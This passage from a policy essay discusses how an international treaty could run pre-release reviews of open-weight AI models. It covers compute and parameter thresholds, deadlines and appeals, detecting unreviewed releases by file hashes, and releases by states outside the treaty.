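Every member must be able to tell which models need a review, even when it doesn't trust the developer. The three measures in China's draft differ greatly on this point.

Anyone can count the parameters in a published file. But a developer can stay under a limit of 2 trillion parameters by training a somewhat smaller model for longer, and a small model may also be dangerous.

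Training compute says more about a model's ability but leaves no clear trace in the weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 300 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 56 trillion. The file is the same size in both cases, so a foreign government would need the developer's records or an inspection of the data centre to know which side of the threshold the model is on.

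Whether a model is in the global top ten depends on who does the ranking and what other developers have released. Two indexes from one testing firm have already ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro differently. A model that was eleventh when its developer applied could move into the top ten if the tests changed, and a dangerous model could drop out if other developers released enough stronger ones.

A treaty could require review of any model that reaches either a compute or a parameter threshold, and let any member refer a smaller model for review if it had evidence of a dangerous ability. The treaty would also have to specify when a modified model needs a new review. A rule based on the amount of extra training would be easy to check against records, but it might have missed GLM-5.3, whose jump in hacking ability came entirely from post-training.

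Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Nobody would apply to publish such a model, so a review before release would not cover it. Other parts of a treaty, such as a training cap, would have to deal with it.

### Secrets, deadlines and appeals

A developer that intends to publish its weights has less to fear from a leak during review than one that doesn't, since the weights will soon be public anyway. It could still lose the secrecy of its training methods and its lead over competitors. A leak would be most serious if the model then failed the review, because the weights would already be out.

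Reviewers could travel to the developer and work on its machines instead of receiving a copy of the weights. The developer would need enough spare chips for them to retrain the model. China's draft makes on-site review more attractive, since putting a restricted model on a foreign reviewer's computers would count as an export. Reviewers would also have to keep some findings secret. They could publish a verdict and general scores, but not the training method that turned the model into a useful guide to making a pathogen.

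Existing procedures suggest a wide range of deadlines, from almost no delay under China's automatic licence to the two weeks Z.ai allowed itself and the up to 30 days provided by the American framework. A treaty could start the review period once the developer has handed over everything on an agreed checklist, so that disputes about missing documents don't use up the time for testing.

If the reviewer misses the deadline, the case could pass to a reviewer in another member state, with a shorter deadline. The delay would then count as neither approval nor refusal, and an office that kept losing cases to other offices would be embarrassed into hiring more staff. A state could still block a foreign model by getting both offices to stall, so the developer would eventually need access to a court or an arbitration panel. In the United States, the First Amendment would require access to a court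 regardless.

The treaty should allow appeals against approvals as well as refusals. Because nobody can reverse an approval once the weights are published, other members should have a short period to object, perhaps a week, between approval and release.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful precedent for deciding whether such an objection stands. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Similarly, an objection to a release could trigger a second review unless most members thought it frivolous. No member is known to have demanded one of these inspections, possibly because states are reluctant to use a power that others could use against them. Objections to releasing weights might instead be too frequent, since they would be an easy way to delay a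 rival's product.

### Finding releases that nobody reviewed

Publication is easier to detect than most treaty violations, because the developer wants people to find the model. The reviewer could issue a certificate for each approved model containing its hash, a short code that is computed from the model's file and changes if the file does. Hosting sites would then check large uploads for a matching certificate. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up a terabyte even at four bits per parameter, and few people upload files of that size.

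This would work for the original release but not for compressed or fine-tuned copies, which have different hashes. For those, a site would have to compare the weights themselves or accept the uploader's word that a copy came from an approved model. It also wouldn't cover file-sharing networks, where no company checks the files. The developer's name would usually be enough to start an investigation, but if the uploader were anonymous, treaty members could have nobody to punish for releasing a dangerous file.

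Small models are the larger gap in an international review, because they would fall below the threshold that triggers it and there are far too many for anyone to review them all. Testing a sample of the most downloaded ones would at least show whether the threshold was too high.

### Releases from outside the treaty

How much a review can achieve depends mostly on whether both the United States and China take part. By a count that Hedlin cites, American developers produced 59 significant models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, while France and Britain produced one each. Hedlin also cites an estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity. A treaty between the United States and China would cover nearly all the developers that could now publish a leading model.

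If China stayed out, the treaty would delay American open models while Chinese developers released theirs, which most people already use, whenever they chose. Members would bear the burdens of a review and get few of the benefits. They would do better to test Chinese models quickly after release and use the results to warn software companies and hospitals.

Even with both countries as members, the arrangement would become less effective over time. A company elsewhere could improve a published model, which costs far less than training one from scratch. A developer could also move its legal headquarters to a country without a review, though it would still need chips, engineers and customers, most of which are in member states.

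To deal with releases from outside the treaty, members could offer foreign developers the same review, so that a company in Japan or the Gulf could earn a certificate even if its government hadn't joined. They could also put the duty on companies that bring an unreviewed model into their markets. The EU's guidelines already do something like this. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product there takes over the developer's obligations. Under a Chinese standard from 2024, companies that offer AI services to the public should use only foundation models registered with the regulator.

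These measures reward a developer for joining the review but would not stop someone from secretly using a downloaded copy. Members would therefore also need an agreed plan for a dangerous outside release, including who tests the model and how fast they share the results. They would also have to decide whether to allow the release of a comparable model they had already refused. If they always allowed it, a company whose model had failed could benefit from a release abroad, as it could under a moving threshold.

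### How far a review can replace a list

A list of controlled weights would need most of the same machinery:

| Requirement | Would a list need it too? |
| --- | --- |
| A trigger everyone can verify | Yes; it would be the wording of the entry |
| Protection of secrets | Mostly if the entry depends on test results; an entry based on compute needs training records but no access to weights |
| Deadlines | Yes, unless the list bans release outright and allows no licences |
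| Appeals | Yes, at least over whether a model is on the list |
| Detection of unauthorised releases | Yes |
| A response to releases by non-parties | Yes |

Choosing a review over a list would save the negotiators little work on enforcement, but they wouldn't have to predict which models will be dangerous. They could set a fairly low trigger, and reviewers could clear most of the models that reached it and refuse the few that did badly. A list based on compute alone would treat all of those models the same way.

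A review also requires states to give up more control than amending a list does. When states amend a list, they vote on the new wording and know what they have accepted. In a review, they delegate the decision on each model to experts, some of them foreign, who work partly from secret evidence. The United States and China may find a crude number easier to accept than a careful judgement by the other side's scientists.

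A review before release would not cover private transfers. A model that failed the review would still exist on its developer's servers, and the developer might sell a copy to a foreign company or have one stolen. A treaty would therefore still need a short list, perhaps with a single entry covering weights above the trigger that no recognised reviewer has cleared. The entry would require a licence to transfer those weights and a minimum level of security for storing them. Clearance would take a model off the list, whereas under the existing public-domain exemptions publication alone does so.
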